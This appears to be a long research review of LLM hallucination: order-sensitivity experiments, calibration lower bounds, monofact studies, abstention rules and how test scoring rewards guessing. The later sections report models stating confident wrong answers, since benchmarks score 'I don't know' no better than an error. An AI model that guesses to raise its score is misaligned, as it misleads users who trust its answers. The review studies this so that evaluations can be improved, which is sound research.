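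The theorem is sound, but the word "budget" is misleading. The model has already read the evidence when it makes the prediction S_π, so q̄ is not a prior. The left side measures how far the model's predictions still are from the truth, not how much it learned from the evidence.

The theorem also sets only a minimum budget for a given success probability. If q̄ is 0.10, the success probability can be at most 0.495 with a budget of 0.5 nats, 0.689 with 1 nat, and 0.951 with 2 nats. Above 2.30 nats the limit is 1. These are upper limits, so a large budget doesn't guarantee success.

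### Reordering the evidence

A person checking a claim against ten passages should reach the same verdict whichever passage comes first, but a transformer may not. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) points out that the invariances of exact Bayesian prediction are not built into the architecture. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, traces the effect of order to the way a model represents position. They trained small transformers on random zeros and ones. Order changed the predictions by no more than rounding error when the models had no information about position, and had a measurable but very small effect with each of four common ways of encoding it.

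The main experiment on evidence order used 3,059 items, drawn from four public question sets and a set of controls in which the evidence was insufficient or out of date. Each item had between 3 and 60 passages of up to 48 tokens. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chose between two labels under 16 different orders. The researchers divided the passages into six consecutive bands and shuffled them only within each band. They then measured the average distance between a label's probability under one order and its average over all 16, and fitted the formula

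average distance = a + b ln n

where n is the number of passages. The slope b was 0.377 for Qwen and 0.147 for Llama, so the spread of answers grew with the logarithm of the number of passages.

This form is consistent with the assumption that moving a passage from position t to t + 1 changes the log odds of an answer by at most C/t, so that moves near the beginning can matter most. The largest possible change is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows like ln n. Because this is an upper limit, the assumption allows logarithmic growth but doesn't require it.

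The reported slopes can't be in the units the paper gives. Between 3 and 60 passages, ln n rises by 3.00, so a slope of 0.377 implies that the average distance rises by 1.13. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average distance from their mean can't exceed 0.5. Some of the growth also comes from how the passages are grouped into bands. With six passages or fewer, each band holds one passage, so shuffling within bands changes nothing and the average distance is zero.

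The effect on probabilities was far smaller in larger models. The slope was 0.0082 for gpt-4.1-mini, 0.0047 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.0035 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which implies a rise of about 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points over the whole range. For gpt-4.1-mini, the spread still grew when the researchers shuffled all the passages freely, so the bands don't fully explain the increase. The slopes were larger in log odds, at 0.183 for gpt-4.1-mini and 0.244 for Llama-3.3-70B. When a model is nearly certain, its log odds can shift without much change in probability. For example, a shift of 0.7 lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.33, but lowers 0.99 only to 0.98.

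Order had a larger effect in an independent test. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B five retrieved passages totalling less than 1,000 tokens. They fixed the position of the passage containing the answer and reordered the other four. The reported hallucination rate under reordering was 50.8% when the key passage came first and 84.4% when it came last. These figures probably count a question as a hallucination if any of the orders led to an error, because a single random shuffle did much less damage. In a fine-tuned version of the model with similar hallucination rates, one shuffle lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points on three question sets. Some of that loss may have come from discarding the search engine's ranking, which tends to put useful passages first.

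Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to give the same correct answer in every order. On one question set, this raised accuracy to 48.1%, compared with 44.8% for similar training that ignored order. Training for consistency across orders did better in five of six such comparisons, which suggests that sensitivity to order causes some errors.

### Errors that survive every order

If order causes errors, averaging a model's predictions over several orders might remove them. Chlon and colleagues found that averaging lowered the log loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. But averaging can't raise the loss above the mean loss of the separate orders, because of Jensen's inequality. They also calculated the loss for the label each model preferred in the original order, whether or not it was correct. The gain therefore measures how much the predictions differ between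 orders, not how much more accurate they become.

The companion paper directly tests accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B saw eight worked examples before each question, and the researchers shuffled these examples rather than any evidence. Averaging over 16 orders changed accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, well within the margin of error. Of the 359 questions the model still got wrong, it got 319 wrong in every order. Looking for disagreement between orders would miss most of these errors, much as semantic entropy misses a false answer that appears in every sample.

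### More support and a smaller budget

In the strongest of the three main experiments, Chlon and colleagues randomly chose whether none, one, two or three of the passages in a prompt supported the answer. Every prompt had four passages, so prompt length can't explain the results. From zero supporting passages to three, the share of questions the model answered rose by 37.5 percentage points, accuracy on those answers rose by 45.6 points, and hallucination fell by 17.6 points. The drop in hallucination didn't come from the model declining to answer more often, since it answered more questions.

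Because the number of passages was fixed, each added supporting passage replaced an unhelpful one, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more support from that of fewer distractions. It also didn't test this account's distinctive claim, that an initially unlikely answer needs more evidence than a likely one. Testing this would require giving the same support to answers the model initially considers likely and to answers it initially considers unlikely.

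The information budget fell by 0.375 nats for each supporting passage. Despite its name, the budget measures how much information the model still lacks about the answer. When the correct label is known, the reference distribution gives it a probability of 1, and the budget becomes the average of −ln q over the different orders, where q is the model's probability for the correct label. For example, if three supporting passages raise q from 0.25 to 0.77, the budget falls from 1.39 to 0.26 nats. This drop of 1.13 nats is about the total fall in the experiment.

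The first version of the paper, from September 2025, stated that hallucination dropped by about 0.13 for each additional nat. The published version instead gives a slope of 0.127 for each nat of decrease. Hallucination did fall with more evidence, but so did the quantity that the theory calls a budget.

### The rule for answering

Chlon and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule for when a system should answer. They first choose a target, such as a success probability of 0.95. They then find q_lo, the lowest probability that the model gives to the desired outcome under any order, and calculate the cost of reaching the target from there:

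required information = KL(Ber(0.95) ‖ Ber(q_lo))

The system divides its information budget by the information required, then answers if the ratio is at least 1 and abstains otherwise. Using q_lo instead of the average is meant to make the rule cautious, because a lower starting probability increases the information required.

They audited the rule on 528 held-out items, with six orders for each. The model was Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned on the four public question sets that supplied most of the items. They fixed the threshold and the orders in advance, so they could not choose settings that happened to give good results. The system abstained on 24.1% of items and hallucinated on none, which gives a 95% interval of 0.0% to 0.7% for its hallucination rate.

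These numbers are hard to reconcile with the same audit's 80.5% accuracy on attempted answers. An abstention rate of 24.1% leaves about 401 answers, of which nearly 80 would be wrong. Chlon and colleagues note that hallucination and accuracy are separate measures and need not coincide. But they define the audit's budget by the probability of the correct outcome, and they don't explain why an incorrect answer wouldn't count as a hallucination.

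A more basic problem is that the audit used the correct labels to calculate the budget, so it doesn't show whether the rule can identify trustworthy answers before the correct answer is known. The rule gives strange results even when the correct label is known. The following calculations assume the model gives the correct outcome the same probability in every order.

| Probability of the correct outcome | Budget (−ln q) | Required for 0.95 | Ratio | Decision |
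|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 nats | 3.52 nats | 1.11 | Answer |
| 0.10 | 2.30 nats | 1.99 nats | 1.15 | Answer |
| 0.30 | 1.20 nats | 0.96 nats | 1.25 | Answer |
| 0.90 | 0.11 nats | 0.02 nats | 6.31 | Answer |

In the first three rows the model favours the wrong outcome, yet under the rule it should answer. This happens because the budget is calculated with a reference probability of 1, while the requirement is calculated with a target of only 0.95. When the orders don't disagree, the budget is therefore larger than the requirement for any q below about 0.981. The main exception arises because the researchers cap each order's contribution at 6 nats, so under the rule the model should abstain if q is below about 0.0015.

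Most abstentions must therefore come from disagreement between the orders. Suppose five orders give the correct outcome a probability of 0.90 and the sixth gives it 0.10. The budget is 0.47 nats and the requirement is 1.99, so the system abstains even though the model is usually right. If all six orders give the correct outcome a probability of 0.10, the system answers even though the model is consistently wrong.

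A table in the paper's appendix includes a similar case, in which the average probability of the correct outcome is 0.167, the budget is 2.64 nats, the requirement is 2.48, and the decision is to answer. But the table's budgets don't fit the audit's formula. They rise from 0.83 nats at an average probability of 0 to 2.95 nats at 1, where the formula gives zero. The appendix also works through an example with an average probability of 0.10 and a budget of 2.0 nats, but with a known label the budget could not be less than 2.30 nats.

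The audit's orders may have disagreed strongly whenever the model was wrong, in which case the rule would have caught those errors. There was plenty of disagreement, since combining orders gained an average of 0.82 nats, far more than in the first experiment. But a simpler rule, such as abstaining whenever the orders disagree, might then do as well without needing the correct answer. To show that the budget improves on that rule, researchers would have to estimate the budget without the correct answer and compare the two.

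### Where the reference could come from

Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that a reference is often unavailable before a system answers an open question. They suggest using the rule where another source can provide the reference. A database could supply the correct verdict on a claim, or a tool could return the right option in a multiple-choice question. For code, the model could write a draft and the system could then run tests on it.

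These cases avoid the problem of the missing label, but they also make the rule less necessary. If the database already has the verdict, the system can use it instead of the model's. If a draft fails its tests, the system can reject it without calculating a budget. More usefully, a separate model trained to check answers could give a probability instead of a definite verdict, but any guarantee would then depend on that model's calibration.

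Software built on the rule can also make the guarantee look stronger than it is. The company deepset documents a version for Haystack, its toolkit for building applications with language models. In one example, the program answers a question about the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics and prints a "risk bound" of 0.000, with a budget of 8.21 nats and a requirement of 1.89. In the theorem, a large budget removes the upper limit on success, so zero is only the lowest possible risk, and the actual risk could be much higher. The program also labels the outcome "answer", which suggests that it is scoring the model's decision to answer rather than the truth of the answer.

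### A narrower published claim

The first version of the paper presented its theory as a general explanation of hallucination. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because more probable text can be encoded in fewer bits. The paper described hallucinations as predictable failures of this compression. It also reported a hallucination rate near zero when the model abstained 24% of the time.

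The version of *Predictable Compression Failures* published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 keeps the theorem and the audit but limits the claim to decisions that can be checked, such as yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and pass-or-fail tests of code. In a summary for general readers on the paper's conference page, the researchers state that they are not trying to solve all hallucination in open-ended writing. The companion paper describes its test with shuffled evidence as an audit of predictions, not as a recommendation for deployment.

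The narrower scope fits the experiments better. A summary contains many claims, each of which may need different evidence, and no single yes-or-no outcome covers them all. The prompts were also fairly short, with at most about 2,900 tokens of evidence, so the experiments tell us little about fabrication in long documents, which other researchers have measured directly.

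## Why would a well-calibrated model still state falsehoods?

A model can hallucinate even if its training text is entirely true. That text always leaves some facts out, and a calibrated model has to reserve some probability for them. If nothing distinguishes the missing facts from false statements of the same kind, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, turns this argument into a theorem, and experiments on small models support its main prediction. The theorem covers isolated facts that follow no pattern, and doesn't explain why a model would add to or contradict a document it is given. In the theorems and most of the experiments below, a hallucination is a false statement.

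### Facts that follow no pattern

Learning a million birthdays does not help anyone guess the next one. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, and also give the example of what and where someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, are different because a model can get them right by learning a rule.

If a birthday is missing from the training text, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and their entropy is 5.90 nats. But a date drawn at random from them is wrong 99.7% of the time, and the model will probably state it as fact, because that is how people write about birthdays. Errors will therefore cluster where entropy is high, even if the model has no tendency to fall back on common text.

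The number of such errors depends on how much the training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts, but Alan Turing found a way, published by I. J. Good in 1953, to estimate how often a new statement would contain one. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 randomly drawn statements, and 2,000 facts appear in it exactly once. A statement picked at random from the set has a 20% chance of containing one of those 2,000 facts, in which case the other 9,999 statements don't contain that fact. A new statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of containing a fact missing from the training set.

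This 20% is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements, including repeats. Its typical error as an estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of statements, but the estimate works only for random samples. Developers often remove duplicate documents from training text. This makes facts look rarer than they are, so the monofact rate may then overstate how much is missing.

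### The lower bound

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3ρ/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ) / n)

The hallucination rate is the share of false statements in text that the model generates without a prompt. ρ is the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n is the number of training documents. Measuring miscalibration requires a second distribution, built by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and spreading each group's true probability evenly over its members. Miscalibration is the largest difference between this distribution and the model's own in the probability of any set of statements, so it lies between 0 and 1.

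The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact and is an independent draw from a source that never changes.
- Every training document is true.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

Real training text is messier than this. Kalai and Vempala expect hallucination to be at least as common there, though they concede it might be less common if, for instance, documents with several facts help a model. The fourth assumption, which is the most restrictive, fails whenever one fact rules out another. For example, a person eating tuna at one café can't be eating soup across town at the same time. A weaker version of the assumption allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others by up to a limited factor, and that factor multiplies the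 third term of the bound.

In the example, the monofact rate is 0.20. Suppose the facts are about lunches, with a million false statements for every true one, and set γ to 0.01. The bound's third term is then 0.0003 and its last is 0.062. A perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 13.8% of its statements, and a model with a miscalibration of 0.05 must do so in at least 8.8%. Once miscalibration reaches 0.14, the bound allows a hallucination rate of zero.

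This version of the theorem works poorly for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 0.82 and the bound is negative no matter how large the training set is.

### Why the bound holds

The proof begins with the Good–Turing estimate, which in the example implies that about 20% of new text from the same source would state facts missing from the training set. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly the same total probability. A program that only recited its training documents would give them none. It would never state a falsehood, but its miscalibration would be at least 0.20, which cancels the monofact rate in the bound.

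Calibration only requires a model's probabilities to be right on average within each group of statements. A calibrated model can therefore give unseen statements slightly less than their share of probability if it groups some of them with statements it has seen. This makes little difference because unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones.

The model then has to divide its 20% among the unseen statements. They are all equally likely to be true, so it can't favour the true ones. If one in a million is true, the model puts, on average, a millionth of the 20% on unseen truths and the rest on falsehoods. This average is taken over the possible worlds that fit the training data. Kalai and Vempala turn it into a guarantee using Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity has a probability of at most γ of reaching 1/γ times its average. The third term is therefore divided by γ.

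They also show that calibration doesn't require a much higher rate, using a simple program that would be useless as a language model. It divides 80% of its probability equally among the facts it has seen and 20% equally among all unseen statements. With 10,000 documents, its miscalibration is at most 0.073 with 99% probability, and its hallucination rate is never above 20%.

The theorem predicts that models will invent facts of the kinds that usually appear only once in the training data. Book and article titles usually appear more than once, because libraries, publishers and other authors repeat them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these have another cause, such as limited memory.

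### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general bound by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in their imaginary test come from error-free training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. For any model,

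error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

|V| is the number of valid statements. When the model answers prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. Miscalibration is now the gap between model and training data in the total probability of the statements the judge accepts.

Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern people missing from the training data. The model answers the other questions correctly, and for each missing person it gives every date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the judge rejects any answer with a probability of 1/364 or less, which includes every date for a missing person. It therefore wrongly rejects the right dates, which are half the test items about missing people and 10% of all test items. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E|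 is 2/364. Miscalibration is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19.5%, and its actual error rate is about 19.9%.

The factor of 2 comes from the test's design. Each error the judge wrongly accepts adds at least 1/|E| to the model's error rate but only 1/(2|E|) to the misjudgement rate. When the judge wrongly rejects valid statements, the misjudgement rate rises by half their total probability in the training distribution. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the training distribution does. At most |V|/|E| of this can fall on valid statements, because each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must fall on errors.

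The bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that, with 99% probability,

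error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. This version treats each question separately, so it doesn't matter that one birthday rules out 364 others. But it needs far more data before it gives a meaningful lower bound on the error rate. The table shows the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model when the monofact or singleton rate is 20%.

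| Training examples | Lunches, 2023 bound | Birthdays, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.8% | no minimum |
| 1 million | 19.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 19.9% | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is roughly right for very large training sets.

They also explain why ordinary training should produce calibrated models. Pretraining minimises the average negative log probability of the training text. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would reduce this loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that number equals the miscalibration, up to its sign. A model that has reached a minimum, and is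 flexible enough to make this adjustment, must therefore have zero miscalibration.

The evidence that real models are calibrated in this sense is indirect. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But choosing among four letters is much simpler than spreading probability over every possible statement, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their kind of calibration takes too much computation to measure for many models.

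### Changing the training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated the same number of new records. Any generated record that did not match a real film counted as a hallucination. As the monofact rate increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

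The direction of the result fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't test the formula closely. A calibrated model should hallucinate almost all the time at a monofact rate of 100%. If the theorem's assumptions held, these models must have been badly calibrated near that rate, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. They don't use the bound to predict exact rates, because the size of each effect varied widely between models and datasets.

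They then deliberately increased miscalibration by giving extra weight to some training records. This leaves the monofact rate unchanged, because the original sample is still missing the same facts. In some cases, extra weight on 312 of 5,000 records halved the hallucination rate. Giving every record extra weight had no effect, because the probabilities returned to their original values.

The last experiments used 10,000 invented biographies and four small transformers, each with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Hallucination was again lower when fewer facts appeared only once. At a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut T5-small's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its answers to direct questions about the biographies stopped improving, whereas without the repetition they continued to improve slowly. Other models responded differently:

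| Models | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, T5-large | less hallucination | little change | little change |
| GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large | more hallucination | 8–10% less hallucination | little change |

So miscalibration doesn't reliably reduce hallucination. Under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less, but whether it does depends on where the probability goes. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition helps when it moves probability from doubtful statements to ones the model has learned well, but they warn that the model may also produce the repeated examples too often. Of the two models, GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots, and its benefit was small and depended on repeating examples early.

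### Does the model have to be calibrated?

A model that gives up calibration does not automatically avoid falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that what matters is whether it makes statements that were not in its training data. They call the total probability of such statements the innovation rate. Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data are true by assumption. They prove that the converse nearly holds too: with probability at least 1 − γ,

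hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|))

K is the maximum number of true statements, and |U| is the number of unseen statements. If the innovation rate is 20%, at most one unseen statement in a million is true, and γ is 0.01, then the hallucination rate is at least 19.998%.

This result does not require calibration or the assumption that unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Das and Srivastava still assume that true statements are scarce and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Without equal expected frequencies, the 2023 bound has an error term that grows with the training set and is already about 1 at 10,000 documents in the lunch example. That bound therefore left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The new bound rules this out for any model that keeps making unseen statements.

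This proof relies mostly on its assumptions that almost all unseen statements are false and that nothing distinguishes the true ones. Given those assumptions, a new statement is almost certain to be false. The result is much weaker when Das and Srivastava restate it in terms of the share of facts missing from the training data, because they have to divide that share by K + 1, where K is the number of true facts. With 10,000 true facts and 20% missing, a perfectly calibrated model would have to hallucinate in only about 0.002% of its statements. The innovation rate is more useful in practice, since anyone with the training data can estimate it by checking which outputs are new.

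Their own tests are limited. They repeated the biography experiment with models that predict each item from the previous one to four items, and the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. In a second test, which used 2,350 customer reviews, a person and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. The two rates were close, but the judges did not check whether the text was true.

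### When some unseen statements are likelier than others

In science, some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others, because chemistry makes some untested formulas far more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a group of plausible candidates to the theory, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the candidates a model proposes, the expected number of discoveries per hallucination lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per hallucination on average. At 10%, it makes one for every nine hallucinations.

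They tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. They set these rates and did not measure them in pretraining text. In the main task, the model received a set of elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the elements' names removed, and had to give the exact formula. A monofact was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared in only one training example. A correct formula missing from the training data counted as a discovery.

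When the test materials came from the same database snapshot as the training data, gpt-oss-20b made more discoveries and more hallucinations as the monofact rate rose. The theory predicts this because both come from the probability that a model gives to unseen statements. The number of different element combinations in the training data might also have explained the rise in discoveries, but discoveries still rose with the monofact rate in a separate experiment that held this number fixed.

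However, hallucination fell as the monofact rate rose on materials that were added to the database later. Between 98% and 99% of the model's output on these materials was new at every monofact rate, so a higher rate could add little novelty and instead replaced some hallucinations with discoveries. Given sixteen attempts at each material, gpt-oss-20b found the recorded formula for 21.3% of them at a monofact rate of 0% and 27.8% at 100%. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the Good–Turing estimate applies only to the source of the training sample, and the later materials had a noticeably different mix of elements. A high monofact rate is therefore a poor guide to hallucination on questions unlike the training data.

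Calibration also mattered. With three or five passes through the data instead of one, calibration error grew with the monofact rate, and the rise in discoveries disappeared. All these results are limited because the test counts only the recorded formula as correct, so some of the "hallucinations" may be valid materials.

### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

The theorems linking calibration to falsehoods concern the probabilities with which a model writes whole statements, not how it might use those probabilities to decide whether to write anything. Well-calibrated confidence should still help a model avoid falsehoods. For example, if a model gives its best guess at a birthday a probability of 1/365, a program can read that number and decline to answer. Kalai and Vempala chose whole statements because one fact has many wordings and because calibration word by word guarantees very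 little. Trigram models are naturally calibrated word by word, yet they write mostly gibberish.

The 2023 theorem also assumes that the model draws its output at random from its distribution. Always choosing the most likely statement changes how often each statement appears, so the output is no longer calibrated even if the model is. Choosing this way wouldn't help with an unknown birthday, because any date the model chose would still be wrong 364 times out of 365.

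Declining to answer helps prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, except in base models, which have been through pretraining only. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

The 2025 bound allows a model to avoid errors by being miscalibrated. Suppose the birthday model correctly answers the 80% of questions it knows and declines the rest. It makes no errors, but its miscalibration is 0.20 because the training text always gives a date. That 0.20 cancels the 20% singleton rate in the bound.

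Pretraining discourages a model from saying "I don't know" because it penalises any refusal that the training text doesn't contain. If a model gave "I don't know" a probability of 99% for unknown birthdays and spread the remaining 1% over the dates, the right date would become a hundred times less likely, adding 4.6 nats to the loss whenever new text stated such a birthday. Later stages of training could accept this higher loss. Kalai and colleagues argue that they often don't because the usual tests reward guessing. This explanation is separate from calibration.

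### Answers based on a document

The argument from missing facts does not apply to faithfulness to a source text. When a model summarises a report, the report contains the information it needs. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why the model must add unsupported claims, because a system could check each claim against the report and discard the ones that fail.

The 2025 bound covers prompts that include documents, but it depends on how well the model's probabilities separate supported claims from unsupported ones. If they separate them perfectly, the misjudgement rate is zero and the bound does not imply any errors. In practice, separating them is hard even for models trained to do it, such as AlignScore. These errors come from misjudging the text in the prompt and need not depend on how often a fact appeared in training.

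Search engines make the distinction less clear, because they supply documents for questions a model would otherwise answer from memory. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the retrieved documents as an addition to the training data. A system that makes statements found in neither the documents nor the original training data is still innovating, and under their assumptions it will still hallucinate.

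Calibration could lead to unfaithful summaries in another way. Both theorems assume that the training examples contain no errors, but most of the human-written summaries in XSum do contain errors if we count anything the article doesn't support. A summariser that matched this training distribution exactly would add unsupported details about as often as the journalists did, even if it understood every article perfectly.

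## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday could say so, so uncertainty alone can't explain why it states a false date. The missing-facts argument covers models that have only been pretrained. For finished models, Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who select models by test score end up with models that guess. The arithmetic is simple and correct, and training experiments show that a different reward makes a model decline more often. It is less certain whether public tests are why current models guess, and whether every model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. In the experiments below, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model could have declined.

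### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, guessing scores q points on average and declining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guessed would score about 10 points and state about 3,640 false dates, while a model that declined would score 0. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has the higher average score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

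Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten tests from four public leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade chat replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer.

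Accuracy can hide how often a model guesses wrong, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues reported in 2025 that o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. A later run used two versions of each question, one of which told the model that only correct answers earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

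| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Once both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate. The table also shows that it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. Without the instruction, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. With the instruction, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right.

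### Penalising wrong answers

A test can remove the incentive to guess by subtracting points for errors. Let a right answer score 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −L. The average score for answering is then

q − L(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

With this penalty, the average score for answering is (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when q is above t and negative when q is below it.

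For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The first version of the 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer. The next table applies four thresholds to the answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score for answering | Better choice |
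|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for declining to answer. With t = 0.75, declining earns 0.75 points and the doubtful answer earns 0.6 on average.

Penalties for wrong answers are common in human exams, and researchers have used them in hallucination tests for years. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to adopt these penalties and state them in each question. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will do best under a severe penalty and one that rarely declines will do best under a mild one, so the ranking depends on a number that neither model was given. Stating the penalty allows one model to do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it declines.

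### What models do when they are told the penalty

The 2026 paper tested this on four leading models of late 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table gives the results when the questions included no scoring rules. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores with and without a penalty of 1.

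| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

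When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the instructions forbade declining, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points in accuracy there came from answering twice rather than from caution.

Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's average score under that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. The incentive in the prompt wasn't enough to stop the models from guessing too often, either because training had left them with a habit of answering or because they overestimated their chances of being right.

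### Training with a different reward

Later stages of training can make a model more or less likely to guess. GPT-4 became less calibrated during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, however, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognise what they didn't know. That can't be a general effect of reasoning, because o4-mini, a later reasoning model, hardly ever declined.

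Changing the reward directly tests the grading argument. Several groups have trained models with a fixed penalty for errors. TruthRL, for example, uses a penalty of 1, which suits only a confidence threshold of 50%. Wu and colleagues tried to train one model for all thresholds by stating the threshold t in each prompt and penalizing errors by t/(1 − t), but their model hallucinated at about the same rate regardless of the threshold.

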